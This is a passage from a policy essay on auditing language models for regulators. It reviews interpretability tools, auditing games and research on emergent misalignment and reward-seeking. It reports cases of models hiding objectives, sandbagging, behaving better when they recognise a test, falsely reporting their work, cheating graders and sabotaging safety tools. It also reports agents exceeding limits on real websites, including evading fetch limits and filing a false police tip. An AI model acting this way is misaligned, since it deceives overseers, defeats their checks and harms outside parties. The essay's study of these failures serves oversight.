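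These conclusions depend on the numbers chosen and on the assumption that correcting harm can wait. Delayed inspection is a poor choice if the first failure is a disaster, or if nobody notices the failure, as when applicants never learn why a bank turned them down. It also works only if the inspector can later find out what the lender's data showed when it trained the model. She can't get that from a Shapley attribution or the finished formula, so the lender has to have kept the data and a dated record of its choices.

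## What examining the internals of large language models adds to an audit

A regulator can inspect a lender after a bad year, but she may not want to wait for the first serious failure of the laboratory's chatbot. Researchers who study models' internals hope to tell her before release whether a model has tendencies or abilities that testing missed. As of late 2026, developers use these researchers' tools in their own audits, but the tools are much more useful for deciding where to look for problems than for showing that there are none.

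### What the tools produce

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. The activation depends on everything earlier in the conversation, so it can contain information that never appears in the reply. Anyone with white-box access can print the numbers, but working out what they mean is hard.

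The simplest tool is a probe, which an inspector could also use to look for an applicant's sex in a bank's neural network. To look for deception in a language model, a researcher collects activations *h* from conversations that she has labelled honest or deceptive. She then fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

probability of deception = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

is high for the deceptive conversations and low for the honest ones. She checks the probe on labelled conversations that she kept back. However, real examples of deception are scarce, so she usually has to stage them, and the probe may learn to recognise something about the staging. Even an accurate probe raises many false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose that ten conversations in a million are deceptive, and that the probe catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would flag nine deceptive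 conversations and about 10,000 innocent ones.

A probe finds only what the researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder gives her a list of candidates instead. It is a second network, which learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary:

*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + …, with almost every *a* equal to zero

Each *d* is a fixed list of numbers called a feature, and each *a* measures how active that feature is. Nobody decides beforehand what a feature should represent, so a researcher reads the passages where it is most active and gives it a label, such as "AI regulation". The label is a guess, which she can test on new text or by changing the feature and watching what the model does.

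Steering means deliberately changing a model's activations. A researcher runs the model on pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as honesty, and takes the average difference between their activations, *v*. She then adds a multiple of *v* to the activations while the model generates its answers. If *v* represents honesty, the answers should become more honest. A large enough change in any direction will affect the answers somehow, so she should compare the result with that of a change in a random direction.

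Circuit tracing tries to show how features combine to produce one particular output. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others and how strongly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used one to investigate a false report by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They told the model to use a program to do a sum whose answer was 491, and rigged the program to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The graph showed that the model had computed its own answer before it ran the program. A feature for "ends in 91" was active while the model was still processing the question, and it outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" from the program's output.

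The same researchers built a tool that describes a model's activations in English anyone can read. One copy of the model turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and another copy turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, and after training they recover 60 to 80 percent of the variation. To test whether the descriptions are meaningful, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a prompt that asked for an odd number but included a line of code rewarding even ones. The model nearly always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation and steered the model with the difference between the activations rebuilt from the two descriptions. It gave odd numbers much more often than when they steered it in a random direction.

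These descriptions also contain made-up details, such as phrases that appear nowhere in the conversation. An auditor can catch those by reading the conversation, but she cannot check claims about the model's reasoning that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across several tokens and confirm them by other methods.

### The case for seeing more than outputs

Casper and colleagues first argue that querying a model can reveal a failure but can't rule one out. They add that tests can mislead, because a developer who knows the questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. This seems right, and it also applies to a bank's loan model, though an inspector can test a far larger share of the cases a loan model might encounter than is possible with a large language model.

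They then argue that access to the weights reveals failures that querying the model does not. With the weights, a program can calculate which change to a prompt would most increase the chance of a forbidden answer. The prompts it finds often look like gibberish, so a human tester would be unlikely to think of them. Programs found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using open-weight models. An auditor who can train the model further can also check how well its safety training withstands this, since training on a few harmful examples can undo almost all of it.

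The weights might also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If a classifier can't tell from the activations whether a user said they were conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. This inference is sound, but auditors will rarely be able to use it, because a capable model that has just processed the words "I'm a conservative" will almost certainly represent them. The auditor will still have to find out whether that representation affects the model's answers.

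Much of the case in "Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" concerns outside-the-box access, which means access to information about how a model was built and tested. People who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. An auditor can use reports of a company's own tests to decide which tests to skip, and details of who rated the model's answers may help her decide which biases to look for. Bryson could accept all of this, since it amounts to reading records of how the model was developed.

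Developers have argued against deeper access. In 2021, while lobbying over the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input-output auditing. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. Google had a point about source code, because the code that trains a network reveals little about what the network learned, but that is not a reason to deny auditors the weights.

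Casper and colleagues show that auditors can do more when they have more access to a model, but they are less convincing about how much auditors gain from understanding it. An auditor can use the weights to search for prompts that produce harmful output, or retrain the model to see whether harmful behavior returns, without knowing what the weights represent.

### Chocolate in every recipe

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams of auditors, who didn't know what it was, to find it.

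According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the researchers trained a hidden aim into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 in two stages. They first trained the model on invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study of reward models, which are programs that stand in for human raters during post-training and score a model's answers. The study described 52 supposed preferences of reward models, such as liking recipes with chocolate in them and disliking advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. The resulting chatbot had dozens of odd habits driven by one hidden aim, which was to do whatever reward models would score highly.

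Three of the four teams identified the aim, and all three had the model's weights and training data. They used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which failed, could only query the model. This result supports Casper and colleagues, but it doesn't show whether the three teams succeeded because of the weights or the data, since they had both.

Later work suggests that the data mattered at least as much. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents and found that interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were both key to winning. But the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder only if the autoencoder's training had included the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the autoencoder may have served as a complicated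 way of searching the training data.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) repeated the game with a new AI auditor and with tools trained only on generic text. Without access to the training data, the auditor found the hidden aim 12 to 15 percent of the time when it could read English descriptions of activations, and less than 3 percent of the time with other tools. So internals can reveal a hidden aim by themselves, although in this experiment they usually didn't. The choice of layer also mattered. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the idea that connected them, which was pleasing a reward model.

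Searching the documents worked well if the auditor searched the right ones. An auditor that could search only the pre-training text often queried "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. Auditors that could search all the training data, including the pre-training text, did worse because they mostly looked in the post-training data, where they expected the problem to be.

These results give both sides some support. A regulator who followed Bryson and demanded the training data would have had the documents that revealed the model's aim, which someone with only the weights would probably have missed. But Marks and colleagues had planted those documents. In a real model, such an aim might come from a handful of examples among billions, or from no particular examples, and searching the data might then find nothing.

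Auditors can also use internals and records together. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of its activations referred to the user as a Russian speaker well before any Russian appeared in the reply. In one conversation these references began before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue, and the model still answered in Russian when researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The researchers suspected that the training data contained prompts that had been translated into English while their answers had not. They searched the data and found such examples. They wouldn't have known what to search for without the activations, and they needed the data to test their theory.

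### Harder games

Queries revealed less in the open version of the game. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on the same invented documents. The model began to act even on five of the preferences they had left out of its later training, which suggests it had learned the general aim. They then trained it not to confess. In the original game, asking the model to continue a passage about a misbehaving assistant had revealed something about reward models 11.4 percent of the time. This trick and other unusual prompts almost never worked on the Llama model.

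Using a sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text, Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature that was active both when the model acted on its odd preferences and when it processed the invented documents. But in the original Llama model, the same feature responded to chemistry and other technical subjects. The researchers already knew the hidden aim when they found the feature, and they say they aren't sure it would have helped an auditor who didn't know the aim.

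Queries did better in a much larger comparison. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a preference for Russia's interests, or scepticism about AI regulation. An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make up to ten guesses at the end of each attempt. The table shows how often one of the guesses was right.

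| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Access | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| A second AI writes many passages for the model to continue as plain text | Black-box | 58.0% |
| A second AI writes many conversations in which the model must continue as the user | Black-box | 53.2% |
| A second AI writes many openings that the model's answers must begin with | Black-box | 51.6% |
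| Results from an automated behavioural tester called Petri | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

Steering models towards honesty hurt the audits because they often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the auditor followed these false leads. Other white-box tools helped with some models. With a sparse autoencoder, the auditor recognised that one group of models was sceptical about regulation in eight of 16 attempts, compared with one in 16 without it. Black-box methods succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on the same models.

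These results count against the claim that auditors need to see inside a model to find hidden behaviour. But the best black-box tools control exactly how the model receives its text, which a chat window doesn't allow, so an outside auditor would still need the company's cooperation. No tool did well on the hardest models, which the researchers had trained on examples of the behaviour and then penalised for confessing. On these models the auditor succeeded 22.2 percent of the time on average, and the best tool raised the success rate by only 2.1 percentage points compared with ordinary conversation. The comparison also depends on the auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model that often ignored its tools. When given the simpler version of the plain-text tool, it didn't use it in two-thirds of its attempts.

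Behavioural audits can work well on models that make no effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work by deleting data or breaking code. An automated tester produced about 2,100 conversations with each of these models and with two harmless ones. A human auditor then used the results to identify all five correctly within two hours, without interpretability tools. A regulator who saw only the automated report would have caught one saboteur and passed the other two, because the report averaged over thousands of conversations and so obscured the incriminating ones.

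Auditing is much harder when a model hides what it can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether auditors could spot sandbagging, in which a model does badly on a test of an ability it has. One team prepared five models. Two gave poor answers unless the prompt contained a secret password, and the other three were innocent but could have distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors spent 160 working hours reading answers, trying different prompts and applying probes. They correctly identified one of the sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly accused all three innocent ones.

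The probes were better than the answers at identifying one of the sandbagging models, but the distracting habits also triggered them, and the auditors couldn't tell which positive results to trust. The auditors then had another 80 hours, during which they could train the models. Training on a single correct worked example from a test restored both sandbagging models to full performance. It also improved some models that weren't sandbagging, so it was a poor way to tell them apart, and the auditors still got only two of five right.

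As a precaution, though, it was the most useful result in any of these games. An inspector who wants to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon needs to see what it can do at its best. A little training may show her that without her having to find out whether the model was holding back. The training example must come from the same test, since training on other tests didn't work. Taylor and colleagues also warn that abilities may be easier to restore in a model that hides them behind a password than in one that learned to hide them in some other way. The inspector needs permission to train the model, but she doesn't need to understand its activations.

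### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness gives auditors another reason to look inside a model, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how this became a practical problem for Anthropic in 2025, when the rate of misbehaviour in its existing tests unexpectedly fell to zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Either the model was much better behaved or it had learned to recognise the tests, and in some conversations it wrote that it thought it was being tested. According to Anthropic's system card, the report it published with the model, researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, and misbehaviour increased in some of the tests. This is strong evidence that the original score overstated how well the model behaved, and auditors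 could not have obtained it by reading the model's answers.

Researchers looked for signs that Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested even when it didn't say so. In a test of whether it would take destructive actions while programming, descriptions of its activations referred to a test in 16 percent of conversations, though the model never mentioned one. The figure was 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, and below 1 percent in ordinary conversations on Anthropic's website.

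Nobody can check these figures against what the model registered, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the figures rose and fell when they should. Signs of test awareness became more common when the researchers steered the model towards it, and usually less common when they rewrote prompts to look more like real requests. The measure therefore responds to changes that should affect it, but it doesn't show how much awareness there is. The researchers read only 50 tokens from each reply. In a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, they found fewer signs in the activations than in the model's own writing.

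A regulator could also ask for more realistic tests, which depend more on a developer's documents than on access to the model's weights. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor the instructions, tool descriptions and code that a developer uses in practice. On their measure of how hard it is to tell an audit from real use, the average score rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent. The rate at which the models cheated on their tasks didn't change significantly. A model can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it, so an auditor needs evidence of both before she dismisses a good result.

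### Written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is an output, not part of the model's internals, so an auditor can read it without access to the weights, although some developers show the public only a summary. It is more informative than a reason the model gives afterwards, because the model uses the text as it works. If a problem is too hard for the model to solve in one step, some of the work has to appear in the text.

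Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by asking a question, then asking it again with a hint pointing to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning would mention it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent. Most of these hints were easy to use without writing anything down, so the results don't show that written reasoning is equally unreliable on long, difficult tasks. They do show that an auditor can't treat the absence of a bad motive in the written reasoning as evidence that the model had none.

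During training, Anthropic instructed Claude Mythos Preview to complete a task without macros, which are small stored programs. The model used one anyway and added a line to its work stating that it hadn't. Descriptions of its activations referred to misleading the grader, but its written text did not mention this.

Written reasoning is also becoming less useful to auditors. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, auditors will depend more on activations, even if the tools for reading them are not ready.

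Developers can make a model's written reasoning less reliable by rewarding reasoning that looks acceptable, since the model may then learn to leave out the parts that don't. An auditor can't easily tell from the text whether this has happened, but she should be able to find out from the training record. A regulator who wants to rely on written reasoning should therefore first ask whether the developer rewarded the model for how its reasoning looked.

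### Amodei's deadline

The best-known case for speeding up interpretability research is *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He argued that AI systems with the abilities of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and that it would be unacceptable for humanity not to understand how they work. He pointed out that a model might not show the most worrying tendencies, such as deceiving people or seeking power, in a test. He hoped for something like a brain scan that could find such faults before release, but he thought it might be five to ten years away at the pace of the time and feared that these systems would arrive first. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most problems reliably by 2027.

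A month earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had published discouraging results from trying to use sparse autoencoders to recognise users with harmful intentions. Ordinary probes did better, including on kinds of prompt that weren't in their training examples, and the team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. This is one task, and probes have an advantage when researchers already know what they are looking for. But the later games mostly produced similar results. In *AuditBench*, sparse autoencoders helped little overall, and in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiment they didn't reliably help the auditor win.

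Neel Nanda, who leads that team, went further in a May 2025 essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He argued that no current line of research, whether it studies a model's internals or its behavior, would give highly reliable assurance that a very capable system wasn't deceiving people. Interpretability tools make errors, they leave part of each activation unexplained, and failing to find deception doesn't prove there is none. He still thought the research was worth doing as one imperfect layer of protection among several.

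Amodei was right that behaviour alone would become a less reliable guide, as the Sonnet 4.5 tests showed a few months later. Nanda has so far been right about reliability. With 2027 a few weeks away, the best published success rate for finding a planted aim without the training data is about one in seven attempts. A stronger auditor might do better on the same model, but real faults may be harder to find than planted ones, because training in a single behaviour tends to leave clear traces of it in the activations.

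The two laboratories' approaches have also become more similar. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that their team had shifted from reverse-engineering whole networks to problems where they could measure progress. A year later, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had made a similar change, from mainly pursuing a full account of how neural networks work to giving more attention to catching hidden misbehaviour and finding the causes of incidents. Both teams still study internals, but a regulator waiting for a complete explanation of a leading model should know that the people best placed to produce one are mostly working on other problems.

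### Require, allow or fund

Regulators should not yet require a particular technique, because the tools change too quickly. In 2026, Anthropic's researchers introduced a method for reading concepts from a model's middle layers, and by October Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) had reported preliminary results for an improved version in *Circuits Updates*. A rule written around sparse autoencoders two years ago would now require companies to run a test that often finds nothing. Nobody knows the tools' error rates either. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate them. The greatest danger of a compulsory scan is that a company could present a clean result as proof of safety, even though the tools missed faults the researchers knew were there in most of these experiments.

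Amodei drew the same conclusion in his essay. He didn't want the law to require companies to use interpretability, because it wasn't clear what such a law should specify. He wanted companies to disclose their safety practices instead, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Such a disclosure would be a process record, which Bryson could also ask for.

There is already a good case for requiring the few developers of the most capable models to give auditors more than query access. The auditors who could only query the model lost the original game, and auditors need permission to train a model to restore its hidden abilities. Casper and colleagues describe ways to grant such access without handing over the weights: auditors can run their methods through an interface that keeps the model on the company's servers, or work in a secure room on its premises. The International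 Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites, and financial auditors work under confidentiality rules backed by penalties. No secure interface yet allows every useful test, so the on-site room is the safer choice for now.

Evidence from a model's internals should count as a reason to investigate further. If activations suggest that the model recognised a safety test, the developer should have to repeat the test in a more realistic form or explain why the result still stands. If there is no sign of recognition, the developer should get no credit for that until someone has measured how often the tools miss it.

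Measuring how much examining internals adds to an audit is a good use of public money. Most of the evidence about internals comes from Anthropic, and much of it concerns Anthropic's own models. Outsiders can't repeat that work without the weights, but they can repeat it on open-weight models, as the British institute did with Llama. A government could pay for many more auditing games in which one team plants faults in a model, another looks for them, and neither works for the company that sells the model.

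## What records of training and deployment leave out

Until someone measures how often tools for reading a model's internals fail, regulators will have to rely mostly on developers' records. Bryson's case for doing so assumes that an official who knows what a developer trained a model to do, on what data, and with what precautions and safeguards should know most of what matters. This is about half true for a language model, because an auditor with good records can see what people decided and can often work out how something went wrong, but will find it much harder to predict what the model will do.

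### The laboratory's file

Governments that buy AI systems already ask for such records. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) examines two checklists for public purchasers: a Canadian directive on automated decisions and guidelines from the World Economic Forum. Both include checks on the training data and monitoring once the system is in use. The Forum's guidelines also include a process log covering everything from modelling and training to implementation. A full file for the laboratory's language model might contain the following.

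| Item | What it contains | Harms an auditor could find from it |
|---|---|---|
| Data inventory | Sources, filters, consent, and which texts other models wrote | Use of private or stolen material; illegal images; languages with hardly any data |
| Training objectives | What each round of training rewarded, with the instructions to raters and the code of automated graders | Rewards for flattery, or for passing a test by any means |
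| Training settings | The starting model, the order of the rounds, saved copies from along the way | Use of a starting model with known faults; release of the wrong version |
| Tests before release | Questions, results, and the limits set beforehand | Skipped tests; bad results that nobody acted on |
| Release decision | Who approved it, on what evidence, and who objected | Managers overruling a warning |
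| Deployment layers | Instructions, filters, access limits, human review | A missing or disabled filter; children using a service meant for adults |
| Operating logs | Conversations, actions the model took, alerts | Misuse; failures that recur; damage to outsiders |
| Incidents and changes | Complaints, repairs, later updates | Slow repairs; an update that made things worse |

Sometimes a single entry in the records is enough to reveal a fault. Shen and colleagues describe health-care algorithms that predicted patients' costs without bias, but whose users treated cost as a measure of how ill patients were. Minority patients had less access to care, so their care cost less, and they looked healthier than they were. An auditor who saw "cost" recorded as the objective could have spotted the fault without running the model.

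The data inventory is harder to interpret. Shen and colleagues point out that engineers can work out how errors in a distance sensor will affect a machine's planned movements. But nobody can say how a given level of disagreement among the people who labelled a set of traffic photographs will affect a car trained on those photographs. Text from the internet is harder still, because most of it has no labels to check.

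Claude resorted to blackmail in a test, and Anthropic believes the behaviour came originally from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on preserving itself, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If that is right, the cause was in the training data, but an auditor who read the inventory of training data before release would have found an entry for web text, which every large language model is trained on, and no reason to expect blackmail.

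### Six thousand pieces of bad code

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, showed that training a model on one subject can change its behaviour on others. They took GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to be safe, and trained it further on about 6,000 requests for help with code, each answered with code that had a security flaw the assistant didn't mention. When they then asked the model eight selected questions about other subjects, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o never did.

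In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the flawed code but changed the requests, so that users asked for insecure code to use in a security class. The resulting model showed almost no broad misalignment. A summary such as "6,000 programs with security flaws" would fit both datasets, so an auditor would need to see the requests as well as the answers, and to realise that the requests mattered. In another version, the flawed code appeared only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. The model trained on it misbehaved only when the prompt contained that phrase, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have passed the model.

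An auditor would probably question a company that trained its model on insecure code, but would be less likely to question one that used good answers to chemistry questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) built two training sets from human-written questions and answers on a chemistry forum, one with the highest-voted answers and one with the lowest-voted. Both sets made models more misaligned on unrelated questions, though the lowest-voted answers had a larger effect. Earlier research had found that harmless further training can undo some of a model's safety training, so the highest-voted answers may have done this rather than taught the model anything bad.

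Zhang and colleagues also looked for ways to predict or avoid the effect. In most cases, the better a model learned its narrow task, the more misaligned it became elsewhere. Changing how the speed of learning varied during training did not produce a model that learned risky financial advice equally well and stayed much safer on other subjects. They had more success using the model's activations on each question before the narrow training, which predicted 20 to 50 percent of the variation across questions in how harmless its answers were afterwards. This is modest support for studying models' internals. They fitted the prediction to scores from models they had already trained and tested, so an auditor can't use it to forecast the damage from a dataset that nobody has used yet.

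The same thing can happen when a developer avoids bad code and is trying to train a good programmer. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports on an experiment that Anthropic published in November 2025, in which researchers trained a model on real coding tasks from the development of Claude. They had given it information about ways to cheat on such tasks, and it learned to cheat. It also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to do any of this. The researchers could prevent much of this behaviour by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. An auditor would have to read the prompts closely to notice that instruction, and might well take it for a mistake.

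Now that these results are public, a company that retrains a model and retests it only on the new subject is being careless. An auditor can see from the company's file that it skipped the wider tests, but not what those tests would have found.

### A liking for wolves

Bad code at least gives a reader of the data something to object to. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues passed a trait from one model to another through data in which a reader could find nothing wrong. They told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the numbers and trained a "student" copy of the same original model on them. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards. Misalignment passed through numbers in the same way. The transfer generally failed if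 teacher and student came from different original models.

Developers often train models on text that other models wrote, so this looks like a serious problem for anyone who relies on inspecting the data. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is much more fragile than it first appeared. LoRA is a cheap way of adapting a model. The developer freezes each original table of weights *W*₀ and trains a small addition to it:

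*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*) × *B* × *A*

If *W*₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million weights. *B* has 4,000 rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and 4,000 columns. With a rank *r* of 8, the developer trains only 64,000 numbers. The factor α scales the addition.

Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment on small open-weight models, using LoRA additions of different ranks. A version of Alibaba's Qwen model that learned from a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 1 percent of its answers at rank 2, 50 percent at rank 32 and 22 percent at rank 256. When they trained all the weights instead of a LoRA addition, the effect disappeared. The effect also depended on the short instruction placed before each conversation. The 50 percent figure came from training and testing with the same standard instruction. It fell to 20 percent when the same model was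 tested with an instruction that called it ChatGPT, and to 13 percent with no instruction.

This should reassure a regulator somewhat about the laboratory's main training runs, which normally adjust all the weights. It is less reassuring for the many businesses that adapt someone else's model cheaply. It also changes what a useful record contains. An inspector would need to know which model generated the numbers, whether the student came from the same original, what rank the developer used and what instruction preceded the data, and would waste her time reading the numbers themselves. Those details are easy to record, but few people would have thought to ask for them before 2025.

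Even a developer willing to share training details may not have them. Cloud and colleagues got their strongest results by training OpenAI's models through the company's online service, and OpenAI doesn't publish how that service adjusts the weights. Nief and colleagues therefore couldn't check whether their explanation applies to the original experiment. A business that adapts a model through such a service also lacks these details in its records.

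### Two models with one record

Even a complete record may fit two models that would act quite differently after release. Much of the training of recent language models is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and an automated grader rewards those that score well. The developer hopes the model learns to do the task, but it may instead learn to work out what the grader rewards and produce that, which researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, the two kinds of model behave identically, and their records show the same data, objective and scores.

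To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed a model's beliefs about what its grader rewarded by training two copies of it on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders preferred finishing the task. They then gave both copies a coding job that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A model that cared about the promise should keep it whichever documents it was trained on.

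The test used copies of OpenAI's o3 saved during a single training run without safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Saved copy of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In the late version, honesty depended almost entirely on whether the grader appeared to reward it. Højmark and colleagues found a similar average trend across 14 coding tests in which the grader and other people preferred different styles of code, though its strength varied between tests. They also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and versions of it that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferences was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in those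 versions.

These versions of o3 were never products, and safety training might have reduced the effect. But the early and late versions came from the same run, under the same objective, so an auditor reading a description of that run would have had no reason to expect the difference between them. The model's written reasoning would not have been enough either, because the two versions acted to please their grader in about 40 percent of conversations but wrote about it in about 31 percent.

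The method falls between the two sides of the debate about what regulators should put first. Testers judge a model by its behaviour, so nobody has to interpret the weights, but they need permission to train the model and, to see a trend, saved copies from different stages. A regulator could require laboratories to keep those copies, which would closely fit Bryson's approach.

### Whether theory could fill the gap

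An auditor could learn much more from a description of training if researchers knew which traits that kind of training favours. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) offers a mathematical framework for why traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. The toy model in *Physics of RL* supports this prediction.

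An invented example shows why variety might matter. A laboratory gives its model a million attempts, spread equally over *K* kinds of task. Each kind has its own good method, which the model tries in 1 of every 100 attempts at that kind. It tries to please the grader in only 1 of every 10,000 attempts, but this works on every kind of task. At first, the numbers of rewarded attempts are

one task's own method: 0.01 × 1,000,000 / *K* = 10,000 / *K*

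pleasing the grader: 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100

With ten kinds of task, each task's own method gets 1,000 rewards, ten times as many as pleasing the grader. With a thousand kinds, each method gets only ten, and pleasing the grader still gets 100. The balance tips at 100 kinds. If the model started out ten times less likely to think of the grader, it would tip at 1,000. *Physics of RL* finds this kind of relationship too: a rarer starting habit can still win if training is varied enough, and the boundary is roughly a straight line when both scales are logarithmic. (The example assumes that success on one kind of task makes the model likelier to try the same strategy on all the others.)

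If this is right, many different training tasks listed in the training records would be a warning sign. At present, an auditor would probably count them in the laboratory's favor, because developers use varied tasks to make models more reliable.

The number of tasks would not be enough, since the answer also depends on how often the model already reasons about the grader when reinforcement learning begins. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes rich-get-richer dynamics, in which habits that are already common get rewarded more often and so become more common. A useful record would therefore include tests of the model's habits just before reinforcement learning began. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) predicts that training moves from simple strategies that score badly to complicated ones that score well,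 and in a small simulated world the changes came in sudden steps. A laboratory that kept only the first and last versions of its model could not show when a trait appeared.

Some aspects of training are already fairly predictable. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* reports that, across 13 models and ten training algorithms, researchers could extrapolate the final change in the weights from an early stretch of training and keep more than 96 percent of the model's reasoning performance. But this predicts how well a model will reason, and regulators worry more about whether it will lie. The evidence for predicting that comes from toy models, small simulated worlds and one training run of o3. It is strong enough to justify making laboratories record more about their training now, while the theory needed to use those records is still being developed,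 but not yet strong enough for an auditor to approve a model from its training plan.

### A tip about a murder

Records have been much more useful for finding out what has already happened. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four kinds of actions Claude had taken on real websites. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal and briefed the White House and each agency involved.

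In July, Claude submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a form on a Philadelphia police website, which filtered it out as spam before it reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the police calling the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

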